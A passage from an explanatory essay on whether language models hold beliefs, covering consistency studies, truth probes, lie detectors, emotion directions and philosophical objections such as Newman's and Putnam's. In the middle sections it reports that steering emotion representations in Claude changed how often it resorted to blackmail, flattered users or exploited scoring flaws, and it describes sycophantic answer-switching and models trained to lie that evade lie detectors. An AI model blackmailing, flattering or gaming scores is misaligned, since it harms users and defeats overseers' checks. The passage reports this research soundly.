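Smolin and Wilder brought this kind of reasoning to language models in September 2026. They asked whether a single number, inferred from some of a model's answers, predicts its other answers. They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three domains:

- **Medicine:** whether a patient in an American health survey has chronic kidney disease, given details such as age, weight and blood pressure history.
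- **Werewolf:** whether a certain player is a werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, given a transcript of what one of the other players has seen and heard.
- **Social science:** which of two versions of a survey experiment produced the higher average result.

The model answered 16 questions about each case. In three, it had to say how likely the event was, using a number, a phrase from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or one of five ranges. In the other 13, it had to make a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these had no further instructions, and the other 12 had instructions in one of three wordings. In the first wording, the model should screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least, say, 20%. In the second, failing to screen a sick patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one. In the third, the model can take a bet that wins four points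 if the patient has the disease and loses one if not.

These three instructions are equivalent for anyone who wants the best average result. If p is the probability of disease and the bet wins r points, its average payoff is pr − (1 − p), which is positive when

p > 1/(r + 1)

With r = 4, the threshold is 20%. Smolin and Wilder also used r = 2, 9 and 19, which give thresholds of about 33%, 10% and 5%.

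They then assumed that each case has a hidden number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief that the event is true. The probability it reports varies around z. For each decision j, its chance of answering yes is given by

logit P(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ × logit(z), with βⱼ greater than 0

where logit(z) is the logarithm of z/(1 − z), and α and β are constants estimated from data. The model becomes more likely than not to say yes once z passes a threshold that depends on αⱼ and βⱼ. Smolin and Wilder estimated these constants from about four fifths of the cases, including some that they used to decide when to stop fitting. For each remaining case they inferred z from the three answers about likelihood and predicted the 13 decisions, and then did the reverse.

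### Why each answer may switch only once

The condition that β is greater than 0 may look like a technicality, but the result would mean little without it. Write a model's 13 decisions about a patient as a string of ones and zeros, such as 1011000101100, and put "0." in front. The result is a number between 0 and 1 in binary notation. If the rule for decision j is "look at the jth digit", this one number encodes all 13 decisions perfectly, and it could do so for any of the 2¹³ = 8,192 possible patterns. The model could be answering at random. (Unrestricted mappings onto a system's internal states raise a related problem.)

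With the restriction, a higher z can only make each yes more likely. Ignoring chance variation, each answer switches from no to yes at most once as z rises from 0 to 1, so at most 14 of the 8,192 patterns can occur. If the model answers yes to screening one patient but no to betting on him, it can't answer no to screening another patient and yes to betting on that one. This is the same kind of prediction as the one about rats that press the lever more but drink less.

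Testing the predictions on answers that were not used to estimate z rules out mere encoding, but the restriction is still needed. Suppose a model accepted a bet whenever it rated the disease as moderately likely, and declined whenever it rated the disease as very unlikely or very likely. An unrestricted mapping could learn this pattern and predict the bets well, but nobody would describe z as a degree of belief that guides sensible bets.

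### How well one number predicts

For the most capable models, the predictions had a concordance of about 0.8 to 0.95 and accounted for roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Concordance is the proportion of pairs of cases with different actual answers that the predictions put in the right order, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. As z rose, these models came close to switching from no to yes at a definite point. The predictions were much less accurate for less capable models, whose answers tended to rise with z, but weakly and with a lot of noise. The figures for some weak models may still be too high, because Smolin and Wilder used only the cases in which all 16 answers were in the required format. Only 63% of cases met that condition for Llama 3.1 70B in the Werewolf games.

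So far the predictions concerned familiar types of question. In a harder, "zero-shot" test, Smolin and Wilder used one formula for all 12 decisions that came with instructions:

logit P(yes) = α + β × [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

Here τ is the threshold that the instructions imply, and α and β are the same for every wording. They estimated the constants from two of the wordings and predicted answers to the third, then did the same across the three domains, and finally changed both wording and domain at once. For the best models, the predictions ranked the answers almost perfectly and accounted for about 60% to 80% of the variation, though transfer to Werewolf was somewhat less successful when only the answers about likelihood were used as evidence. These predictions are more impressive than the main result, since a statistical summary of past answers about kidneys would normally be useless for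 predicting bets on werewolves. For weaker models, they were considerably worse than the earlier ones.

The weaker models also responded differently to equivalent instructions. They often required a higher z to accept a bet than to make the same choice when it was worded differently. A cautious person might do this too, so it is not necessarily irrational. Smolin and Wilder suggest that such models can have degrees of belief that don't correspond to probabilities. The strongest models showed little of the effect.

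A model's decisions might depend on more than one hidden variable. If its impression of how serious the disease would be had influenced some decisions separately from its probability, adding a second hidden number should have improved the predictions. Smolin and Wilder tried this in all 27 combinations of model and domain and found no detectable gain. Allowing more flexible monotone curves made no difference either. For the best models, though, the reported probability alone supplied over 90% of the predictive performance that all the other answers together provided. A behaviourist might find this encouraging, because for these models the answer to one simple question is almost as useful as the inferred belief.

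### What could make the answers agree

Unlike the experiment with the levers, this one obtained each of the 16 answers in a separate run, in which the model received the whole description of the patient again and had no memory of earlier runs. For a given patient, chance variation in one answer is therefore independent of chance variation in another, so there is no remaining correlation for a hidden state to explain. The evidence comes from differences between patients, and it resembles Miller's diagram more than the table of 200 rats. Many details of a patient affect many answers, and they seem to do so through one number.

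That number could be merely what MacCorquodale and Meehl called an intervening variable, a convenient summary of how the details of a case affect the answers. It might also measure a state that the model computes afresh in each run and uses to answer whatever question it is asked. Or the model might handle bets, thresholds and probability reports by different methods that each weigh the evidence well, just as sixteen competent doctors who never spoke to each other would give fairly consistent answers about the same patient. Either separate methods or a shared state would explain why the more capable models are more consistent, since both could improve with capability.

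Mistakes are more informative than successes here, because a model that uses one estimate for everything should make the same error everywhere, while separate methods might err in different directions. In a related test, Smolin and Wilder measured how much a model's decision reveals about whether the patient has the disease to someone who already knows z. For capable models the average was below 5% on their scale, so the decisions made little use of relevant information that z left out. This counts against separate methods that draw on different parts of the evidence, but less against separate methods that all learnt the same errors from the same training text.

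A further experiment did hold the case constant. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, first wrote some reasoning about a case and then answered questions about it. For each of 30 cases per domain, Smolin and Wilder collected five pieces of reasoning and asked for a probability five times after each. About half of the variation within a case depended on which reasoning the model had written. In a larger version with all 16 questions, answers that followed the same piece of reasoning generally predicted each other better than answers that followed different pieces. Sober looks for this correlation when a single state has two effects. But the common cause here is a text that anyone can read, and Skinner would readily have called it part of the environment.

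If a model's estimate for the same patient changes with what it has just written, it is sometimes better to attribute the belief to the model together with that text than to the model in general. Answers after different reasoning still predicted each other to some extent, so the model's training also contributes to the belief.

Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. An interpretationist would find this denial puzzling, because on that view having a belief mostly consists in this kind of predictive success. Someone who thinks that a belief must be an inner state with many effects would also want to find something in the network that varies with z, alter it while keeping the patient's details the same, and see whether the bet, the screening decision and the reported probability all change together.

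## Whether looking inside a network shows what it believes

Smolin and Wilder's results left open whether a language model computes one estimate of how likely a disease is and uses it for all its answers. Anyone who has the model's files can look inside for such an estimate. But a state can be unobservable either because nobody has recorded it, as with most of what happens in a living brain, or because people have recorded it but have not identified it as a belief. Full access to a network removes the first difficulty but not the second.

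Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model from Meta, has 32 layers, each of which computes a list of 4,096 numbers for every piece of text the model reads. A researcher can print every list as the model reads "The city of Paris is in France" and still not know which of the numbers, if any, are a belief. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) imagine scientists with this kind of access to brains. They note that many authors have expected that such scientists would still be far from understanding thought, because good explanations describe what brain activity computes and represents. Herrmann and Levinstein similarly note that we have perfect access to a network's numbers, but the algorithms those numbers implement are opaque.

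Full access to a network's internals therefore does not answer the semantic objection, but it makes any proposed definition of belief easier to test. Someone who defines belief by its causal role can alter a candidate state in the network and see what happens.

### How a linear probe works

The usual tool for finding candidates is a linear probe, which only multiplies numbers by weights and adds them up. To train one for truth, a researcher proceeds as follows:

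1. Write many statements that the model should be able to judge, about half of them false, and label each one.
2. Give each statement to the model and record the hidden state at one layer, usually for the last piece of text. Information in these models flows only forwards, so earlier positions have not received the whole sentence.
3. Subtract the average of all the recorded lists from each list. Call the result h.
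4. Choose a list of weights w, multiply each number in h by its weight, and add up the products to get a score, w·h. Turn the score into a probability that the statement is true, p = 1/(1 + e^(−w·h)).
5. Adjust w until the probe gives high probabilities to true statements and low ones to false statements, and then test it on new statements.

The probe receives only the hidden state, not the text. The probe's weights define a direction, and moving a hidden state along that direction raises p. Researchers call it a truth direction if it separates true statements from false ones.

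A direction can do this without tracking truth. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, t and m. The first, t, is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The second, m, is 2 if the city and the country in the statement belong together and −2 if they don't, whether or not the statement contains "not". A researcher who trains a probe only on affirmative statements might end up with the direction w = (1, 2).

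| Statement | Hidden state (t, m) | Score | Probability of "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (1, 2) | 5 | 99% |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | (−1, −2) | −5 | 1% |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | (1, −2) | −3 | 5% |
| Paris is not in France (false) | (−1, 2) | 3 | 95% |

The probe is right about every affirmative statement, including new ones, so the usual test doesn't reveal that it relies more on m than on t. This reliance makes it wrong about every negated statement. If the researcher retrains it on all four kinds of statement, m no longer predicts truth and the probe relies on t instead. This fixes the errors on negated statements, but some other property may still correlate with truth in all her examples.

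### The failures on negated sentences

Something similar happened with the early truth probes. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes (small neural networks rather than linear probes) on statements about subjects such as animals, cities and companies, and found that they worked fairly well on a subject left out of the training. Levinstein and Herrmann, who later proposed the four conditions for belief, repeated this on a larger model, LLaMA 30B, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). The probes again did well, but they did worse when the statements contained "not". The table gives the range of accuracy over three layers, where guessing would score about 50%.

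| Subject | Affirmative statements | Negated, after training on affirmative ones only | Negated, after training that included negated statements on the other subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

For the last column, the training data also included the affirmative statements whose negations were in the test. A probe that had detected the network's record of what is true should have classified these negations easily. Scores well below 50% suggest that the probes had detected something like m.

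Collin Burns and colleagues had tried to do without labels. Their method gives the probe pairs made up of a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻, and trains it to minimise

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + (the smaller of p(x⁺) and p(x⁻))²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term keeps the probe from answering 50% to everything. Burns and colleagues often reported accuracies above 80%. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on simple sentences, accuracy was between 50% and 57%, and 50% is the lowest possible score because one can reverse the answers of any probe that scores lower. Most of their probes only detected whether a sentence contained a negation. At the last layer, the average output was 0.97 for affirmative sentences and 0.04 for negated ones. Both terms are zero for a probe that gives 1 to every affirmative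 sentence and 0 to every negated one, regardless of which sentences are true.

Better training might cure this particular fault, but Levinstein and Herrmann think that coherence can never isolate truth. For any statement x and any property P,

Pr(x is true and has P) + Pr(x is false or lacks P) = 1

so a probe that tracked "true and commonly believed" could be just as coherent as one that tracked truth. Labels have a related weakness. People can label only statements whose truth is clear to them, which excludes "France is hexagonal" and "We are morally responsible for our choices". Among the statements that remain, nearly all the true ones are also commonly believed, easy to verify and acceptable to say.

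Later researchers found ways to handle the negation problem. In 2024 *Truth is Universal* described a classifier that separated simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. It used two directions, one that tracks truth in general and another that reverses when a sentence contains "not", much like t and m. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that the failures depend more on the language model than on the probe, although it sets a low standard for successful transfer by counting anything better than chance.

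### How far truth directions transfer

A probe might also succeed because true and false statements use different words. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checks for this with a classifier that has only the wording of each statement. On most of the standard sets of statements, this classifier does little better than chance. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark's linear probes from 2023 transferred from one set to another much better than the classifier did, so the probes do find something that the network has computed.

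One exception occurs when the training statements say that one number is larger than another and the test statements say that one is smaller. The wording classifier then gets every answer wrong, while the probe gets 7% right on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and 55% on the 70-billion version. "Fifty is larger than forty" is true and "Fifty is smaller than forty" is false, so anything that tracks whether the bigger number comes first will get the test statements wrong. The probe on the smaller model had presumably found a property of this kind.

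More recent experiments mostly measure concordance, reported as AUROC, on which guessing again scores 0.5. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of four models with two to nine billion parameters. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities was almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. In layers 4 to 10, however, its concordance on negated statements was close to 0, meaning that it almost always ranked false statements above true ones. At layer 7, the direction that reverses with negation accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation, and the general direction for about 10%. (The ratio is similar in the two-number example, where m varies four times as much as t.) By the middle layers the general direction had become dominant, and the probe worked on negated statements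 too.

This can't fully explain the 2023 failures, because Levinstein and Herrmann used layers 52 to 60 of a 60-layer model. Their probes, statements and model were also different, and any of these may have mattered.

Transfer was worse when the model had to work something out. One task used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on lists of two cities had a concordance of 0.57 on these five-city lists, whereas a probe trained on five-city lists reached 0.82. Probes trained on one-step arithmetic also did much worse on sums with two or three steps. If the model has not worked out the answer, it has no belief for the probe to find, so the probe should fail. But the concordance of 0.82 shows that the hidden states for five-city lists did contain some information about the answer, in a different direction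 from the one the two-city probe had learned.

Poulis and colleagues also found that the truth direction depends on whether the prompt asks a question. When they put "Is the following correct?" before a factual statement, the direction became almost perpendicular to the one found without it. With the question, probes trained on one-step arithmetic transferred perfectly to simple facts. Reading a sentence and judging it may be different processes in the network, as they can be in people.

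Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested probes on statements that are true by definition, by observation, by logic or within a fiction, and on statements about whether conduct is ethical. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one of these kinds worked well on the rest, but failed almost completely on what they call sycophantic lying, with a concordance of about 0.55. To produce such cases, they asked the model a science question, then asked it again with a note from a user who claimed relevant expertise and preferred a different answer. They counted it as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer.

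A probe trained on all these cases together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training on a single kind of case fails to find it. The two-number example shows that this can happen, since t was present even though the probe missed it. But a probe can also add several unrelated directions together, and the sum may work on every kind of case even if nothing in the network corresponds to it. This is unlikely for the five kinds of truth, because probes transfer between them directly, but it is a real possibility for sycophantic answers.

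It is also unclear what the model believed in the sycophantic cases. Ying and colleagues take its first answer as its belief. But a model may reasonably change its mind when someone with a doctorate in mathematics says that the answer is A. It would then not be lying, and a truth probe should not detect a lie. We can't tell whether the model changed its mind or lied without a view about what counts as its belief in that context, which the probe was supposed to supply.

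Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tried to avoid this problem by training 13 models to say the opposite of what they believe and verifying the beliefs in their written reasoning. On models that were only prompted to lie, every detector he tested improved as the models became more capable. On the 13 trained models, the detectors that rely on activations or answer probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that reads the written reasoning still did well, with an accuracy of 82% when truthful and lying cases count equally, partly because the verification favoured beliefs that show up in such reasoning. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors cannot support confident claims about what models believe. He still had to use one sign of belief to grade the others, so a probe that disagreed with the written reasoning counted as mistaken.

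Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered statements by adding typos, translating them into French and Spanish, or rearranging them into the word order that Yoda uses in *Star Wars*. They trained new probes on the altered statements, so poor transfer from the original statements could not explain the results. True and false statements became harder to separate as the text became less like the model's training data, even for questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form. The effect of translation and word order counts against the idea that these models represent truth in the same way whatever the wording. The effect of typos is weaker evidence, because typos may just make a sentence hard to understand.

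*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that probes that can classify statements only as true or false often confidently assign one of those labels to statements that are neither. Such a probe cannot indicate that a model has no belief on the matter, a verdict the MASK rule allows.

### Information, use and misrepresentation

Even if researchers found a direction that separated true from false statements of every kind, they would still have to show that the network uses it. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a man who forecasts share prices by asking his uncle, who is always wrong, and predicting the opposite. The man's forecasts are accurate and based entirely on what his uncle tells him, but they are not what the uncle believes, since the uncle buys shares based on his own bad forecasts.

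Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three tests for whether a pattern of activations represents a property:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses this information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** it is possible, at least in principle, for the activations to get the property wrong.

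A successful probe is enough to pass the information test, and its score shows how much information there is. If half the statements are true, someone who knows nothing about a statement lacks one bit of information about its truth. Let the probe's loss on a statement be −log₂ of the probability it gave to the right answer. Then, on average,

information in the activations ≥ 1 bit − average loss

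A probe that always gives 90% to the right answer has a loss of 0.15 bits, so the activations contain at least 0.85 bits about truth. But this test is easy to pass. Anyone who knows some geography can tell from the words "Paris is in France" that the statement is true, and a large enough probe could learn the geography itself. Harding therefore prefers probes small and simple enough to resemble how later layers might read the information.

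The use test requires researchers to alter the hidden state so that it carries less information about the property, without changing its other information, and check whether the model's output gets worse in the way they expect. For example, a model completing "the man with the children" might give 99% to "is" and 1% to "are". If researchers remove the information about whether the subject is singular, the two probabilities should move towards 50% each. If the model instead gives 99% to "was" and 1% to "were", the researchers have changed something else.

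In practice it is difficult to remove all the information about one property and nothing more. In the two-number example, researchers could set t to 0. But m still indicates whether the city and country belong together, and if the later layers have access to the word "not", they can use it with m to work out whether the statement is true. The output might not change, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that the network had never used t. To address this, Harding requires that the intervention reduce the information available to every plausible probe, which experimenters can only approximate by training many probes.

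The misrepresentation test also needs an intervention. Suppose the language model BERT rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and somebody suggests that it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. Researchers can push the hidden state towards "noun" without changing the other information it encodes. If BERT then accepts the sentence, the suggestion was probably right. A truth probe alone can't show misrepresentation, because when it classifies a true statement as false, the model may have a false belief, or the probe may be wrong about what the model believes.

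*Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves out the misrepresentation test on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing on their own. That may be right about representation in general, but it is hard to see how a state that could not be false could be a belief.

The evidence on use is less encouraging than the evidence on information. Ying and colleagues moved hidden states along different truth directions and measured how confident the model was in correct answers relative to incorrect ones. Directions specific to one kind of statement increased this relative confidence, while the general direction slightly reduced it. The direction that transfers best seems to have the least influence on what the model writes. If these results hold for other models, uniformity and use will favour different representations, and Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions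 do not rank the two criteria.

### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

A truth probe also needs a researcher to supply the statement. It can indicate whether the network treats "the code failed" as true, but not what the network has beliefs about when nobody supplies a statement. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a more ambitious programme, which aims to explain what AI systems do in terms of their attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be. He calls the central challenge thought logging, which means building a system that lists all of an AI's most relevant attitudes as they change over time.

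The programme is related to a problem that David Lewis set in 1974, which was to work out what a man called Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean, given all the physical facts about him. Donald Davidson had allowed the interpreter only Karl's behaviour. Researchers now have the same complete information about a neural network that Lewis assumed about Karl.

Much existing work looks for concepts. For instance, researchers can find a pattern of activation that occurs whenever a text is about the Golden Gate Bridge. Chalmers argues that finding concepts is not enough, for two reasons. First, the same concepts can make up different propositions. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Second, a system can have different attitudes to the same proposition. An AI that represents a war as having broken out may believe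 that it has, want it to, or merely suppose it for the sake of argument.

In the case of the failed code, a pattern for "failure" might be active because the model believes that the code failed. It might also be active because the user is worried about failure, because the model is considering what to do if the code fails, or because the tool has just reported no failures. A researcher who found the pattern would know what the model's processing was about. To find out whether the model believed that the code had failed, she would have to look at what the pattern does, e.g. whether it leads the model to start repairing the code.

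Chalmers also distinguishes active judgements from standing beliefs. In a network, judgements would be in the activations and standing beliefs in the weights. Probes measure activations, so at best they find judgements. This may help explain why Poulis and colleagues got different truth directions with and without a question, since a model that processes a sentence without being asked about it may never judge whether the sentence is true.

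Chalmers expects that "belief" and "desire" may be too crude for AI, and that researchers will have to develop more exact categories. He also allows for "generalized" attitudes, which do not require a mind. In this sense a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have 70 degrees as its goal. This avoids the question of whether machines have minds, but it doesn't answer the semantic objection. Someone still has to specify what makes one state of a network a goal and another a model of the world, which Chalmers considers part of the programme.

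### The case of emotion

Emotion words also name states that nobody observes directly. In 2026 Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic looked for those states in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and published the study as *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*. They used stories about characters with various emotions. The instructions for writing the stories banned the emotion's name and its synonyms, so a story about a desperate man might mention that he has lost his job, his wife has left him and he faces arrest. They obtained a direction for each emotion from the model's activations.

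According to Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, these directions worked in many different contexts, and related emotions had similar directions. The main differences among them corresponded roughly to how pleasant an emotion is and how excited it makes people. The model also represented the speaker's emotion separately from the other party's. Sofroniew and colleagues then changed the strength of these representations while the model was working, which altered its preferences and how often it resorted to blackmail, flattered users or exploited flaws in how a task was scored. They call the states "functional emotions" and do not claim that the model feels anything.

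The decoding part of this result is weaker than it looks. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated the procedure with static word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent each word by the words that appear near it in ordinary text and do not change from one sentence to another. Averages of these vectors were enough to identify emotions, even on new topics. Removing every text that contained an emotion word or a synonym lowered the score by only about one point, to between 0.78 and 0.81. Words such as "arrest" tend to occur near "desperate", so texts without "desperate" can still contain plenty of clues to the emotion. *Do LLMs “Feel”?* (2026) also used texts without emotion words, and it attributes any remaining differences in activation to an emotion mechanism. That conclusion needs a similar check, at least if the texts for different emotions also differ in their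 other words.

In Harding's terms, the word vectors cast doubt on whether passing the information test shows much here. An average of word vectors cannot make a model commit blackmail, so this doubt does not extend to the evidence of use from the interventions, which are the stronger half of the study.

Zare, writing in September 2026, measures the findings against the four conditions that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed for belief. She finds that use has the best support, though only in a weak sense. The interventions show that the representations affect behaviour, but not that they change appraisal, attention, memory and readiness to act together, as fear does in people. Coherence has partial support because similar emotions have similar representations, but nobody has systematically tested whether rewording a text changes them. It is also unclear what coherence would require, since emotions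 do not imply one another as statements do. Uniformity is not yet established. The representations carry over from one speaker to another, but that is different from working the same way across subjects.

A belief that it is raining is accurate if it is raining, but Zare sees no fact that would make a representation of fear accurate in the same way. The closest equivalent is whether the emotion is appropriate to the situation, which is a question about how one ought to respond. This argument seems more convincing for shame than for fear, because whether a dog is dangerous is largely a matter of fact, and someone terrified of a harmless puppy has arguably got something wrong. Even so, researchers would find it harder to label situations as deserving fear or shame than to label statements about cities as true or false.

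*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) compares Claude's representations with biological emotions instead, and is more sceptical. Human emotions do not have uniform signatures in the brain, so the consistent and separate representations in Claude are, if anything, a difference from humans. Emotions in animals also reorganise attention, the speed of decisions and motivation, whereas Claude's representations change what it writes without doing this. The first difference matters only to someone who defines emotion by its underlying nature, but the second should also concern anyone who defines it by its causal role.

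Chalmers's distinction between concepts and attitudes applies here too. A model needs a representation of fear to write about a frightened character, and Zare notes that the directions for the current speaker overlap with those from stories about other people. When researchers strengthen "desperate", the increase in blackmail is consistent with two explanations. The model may be in a state that works like desperation, or it may be writing what a desperate person would do because the altered activations make that continuation more probable.

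Luo Lab's *How Emotions Affect LLMs* notes that every component of a language model can be inspected, but the principles by which the components work together remain unclear. For further evidence, Zare suggests checking whether a model's representations of emotion follow what has happened to that model in a way that the emotion concepts in its training text can't fully explain, as they should if the model has emotions of its own. Repeated failure at a task might produce such an emotion. This is hard to test because a language model usually gets information about its own failures from text in its context, much as it does about a character's.

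## Whether a causal role singles out one inner state

When researchers strengthened the representation of "desperate" in Claude, it blackmailed more often. This could have come from a state like desperation or from an imitation of a desperate person. If mental states are defined by their causal roles, a complete account of causes and effects should settle such questions. Lewis required exactly one state to fill the role of a belief. But perhaps a great many states fill it, depending on how a brain or a network is divided into states, in which case "belief" would have a definition but wouldn't refer to any particular state.

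### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman found a fault of this kind in Bertrand Russell's theory about physics, which held that people can know only the structure of the unperceived world. Newman (1928) replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* that such knowledge would amount to almost nothing.

He began by defining two systems as having the same structure if we can pair their members one to one, so that things are related in one system exactly when their partners are related in the other. For example, we could map a group of people by drawing a dot for each person and a line between the dots of any two who are acquainted. The map has the same structure as the group, although lines are nothing like acquaintance.

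A chain of three things is a very simple structure. The first bears a relation to the second, the second bears it to the third, and the relation holds nowhere else. Suppose someone claims that some relation arranges a coin, a teapot and Mars in a chain.

1. Give the coin first place, the teapot second and Mars third.
2. Let R be the set of ordered pairs {(coin, teapot), (teapot, Mars)}.
3. If any set of pairs counts as a relation, R is a relation, and it forms a chain.

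So the claim is true, and it would be true of any three things whatever. The same method works for every structure. If S is the original relation, and φ pairs each member of the original system with one of our objects, then

R = {(φ(a), φ(b)) : a bears S to b}

has the same structure as S. Ketland, in *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification*, gives the proof in this general form. To learn that some relation or other gives a collection a certain structure is therefore to learn only how many things it contains. The claim about the chain would be false of a coin and a teapot alone, but only because there are two of them.

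### How much a Ramsey sentence claims

Newman's method can supply values for the variables in a Ramsey sentence. William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman developed this point in 1985, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007). If a theory is consistent and everything it implies about observable things is true, then its Ramsey sentence must also be true, provided that the world contains the right number of things. Ketland found this very nearly correct and worked out the exact condition, which is that the theory must have a model (an arrangement of things and relations that makes it true) that agrees with the observable facts and has the right number of unobservable things.

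His example is the theory that moments of time, ordered by "before", have the same structure as the real numbers ordered by "less than". If we treat "moment" and "before" as theoretical terms, the Ramsey sentence means only that there are some things and some relation with that structure. Ketland calls the result "physics without physics", since the sentence is true if there are enough things, whatever time is like.

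If the same were true of psychology, the semantic objection would be right. A theory of belief and desire would make claims only about conduct and the number of inner states. How far the argument reaches is disputed. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of it. On the first, we replace every non-logical word with a variable, and our knowledge does reduce to the number of things there are. On the second, Russell meant that we know the actual pattern of relations among things but not which things they are, and that knowledge is far from trivial.

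Lewis's definitions are safer than Russell's theory in one respect, because Lewis kept the word "cause". The coin, the teapot and Mars form a chain under R, but the coin didn't cause the teapot. A state with the role of belief must actually result from dark clouds and help cause someone to take an umbrella, and listing pairs can't create those causal relations. However, Lewis's variables still range over states, and he needs some limit on what counts as a state.

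### Putnam's rock

Putnam used this gap in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988) to argue that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton, a machine described only by a list of states and rules for moving between them. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers 1996) reconstructs the argument using an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, and a rock over the period from 12:00 to 12:07.

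1. The rock's total physical state is never the same twice, if only because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it.
2. Let s₁ be the collection of total states that the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ the collection for the second minute, and so on up to s₇.
3. Define a as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇", and b as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆".
4. The rock then goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, just as the automaton goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A.

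Putnam added that the changes from a to b were causal, because the laws of nature and the rock's surroundings together determined each one. The same method works for any list of states, including one proposed as a description of a mind.

Putnam's argument about automata with inputs and outputs matters more for belief. A rock can't take an umbrella, so it does not implement an automaton that does. But Putnam argued that anything with the right inputs and outputs implements any automaton with those inputs and outputs, since we can always group its inner states to match the automaton's. If so, functionalism would imply behaviourism, because having the right inner organisation would just be behaving in the right way, and defining a mental state by its role would amount to defining it by behaviour.

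### Chalmers's causal reply

Chalmers objects that the rock only happens to go through the right sequence. To implement an automaton, a system must move to a state corresponding to B whenever it is in a state corresponding to A, however it got there. If a lorry had driven past at 12:03, the rock might have gone into a state that is neither a nor b. The automaton may also have rules for states that never occur in those seven minutes, and nothing in the rock corresponds to those rules.

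He then shows that this reply is not enough. Suppose an object contains a clock (a part that reliably runs through a series of states) and a dial (a part that stays wherever someone sets it). We can group combinations of clock and dial readings so that the object obeys all the rules of any automaton without inputs, including the rules for states that never come up. For automata with inputs, the object also needs a record of every input so far. For example, one machine always prints 0, while another works out whether its input is a prime number and then prints 0 regardless. If the first machine has a dial and a record of its inputs, it counts as implementing the second. Similarly, two people who behave alike would count as having the same inner organisation if both carried a video camera and a dial.

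Chalmers's remedy is to require more structure. A state of a mind is a combination of many parts, each of which depends on several others, rather than a single item. He therefore describes minds by automata whose states are lists, [S¹, S², …, Sⁿ], and requires each entry to correspond to a separate physical region of the system. This condition is very hard to meet by regrouping. One could make every part store a copy of all the others, but a list of three parts would then triple in length at each step, and after 100 steps it would be 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, times as long. No such system could exist in practice, but Chalmers still regards its bare possibility as a defect in his definition.

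Some philosophers doubt that unrealised possibilities should matter. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Mark Bishop (2002; not Stich's co-author) defends the weaker result that over a limited period every open system goes through the same sequence of states as a given automaton running its program. Chalmers agrees that a rock can match a sequence, but so can a videotape of someone's life, and a videotape doesn't think. Bishop's doubt may have some force for conscious experience, which seems to depend on what is happening at the time. It has less force for belief, because someone who believes that it will rain would take an umbrella if she went out, and this is true of her even if she stays in.

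A system can also satisfy Chalmers's conditions for implementing several automata at once. He accepts this, saying that one lump of matter may support more than one mind, just as a computer may run two programs. Shagrir thinks such cases undermine the thesis that implementing the right automaton is enough for having a mind. They are a problem for Lewis too if the role of belief is filled by different states in different automata.

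### Swapping values inside a small network

For neural networks, researchers can test a claim about inner organisation by experiment. Geiger and colleagues explain how, using a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and should answer "yes" if both pairs match or both pairs differ. A simple algorithm for the task sets B₁ to 1 if the shapes match and to 0 if they don't, sets B₂ in the same way for the faces, and answers "yes" if B₁ equals B₂.

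Their small network has four inputs, x₁ and x₂ for the shapes and x₃ and x₄ for the faces, each either 0 or 1. Its first layer computes

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

Let d be h₁ + h₂, which is 1 if the shapes differ and 0 if they match, and let e be h₃ + h₄, which does the same for the faces. The rest of the network computes

y = max(0, |d − e| − 0.99(d + e))

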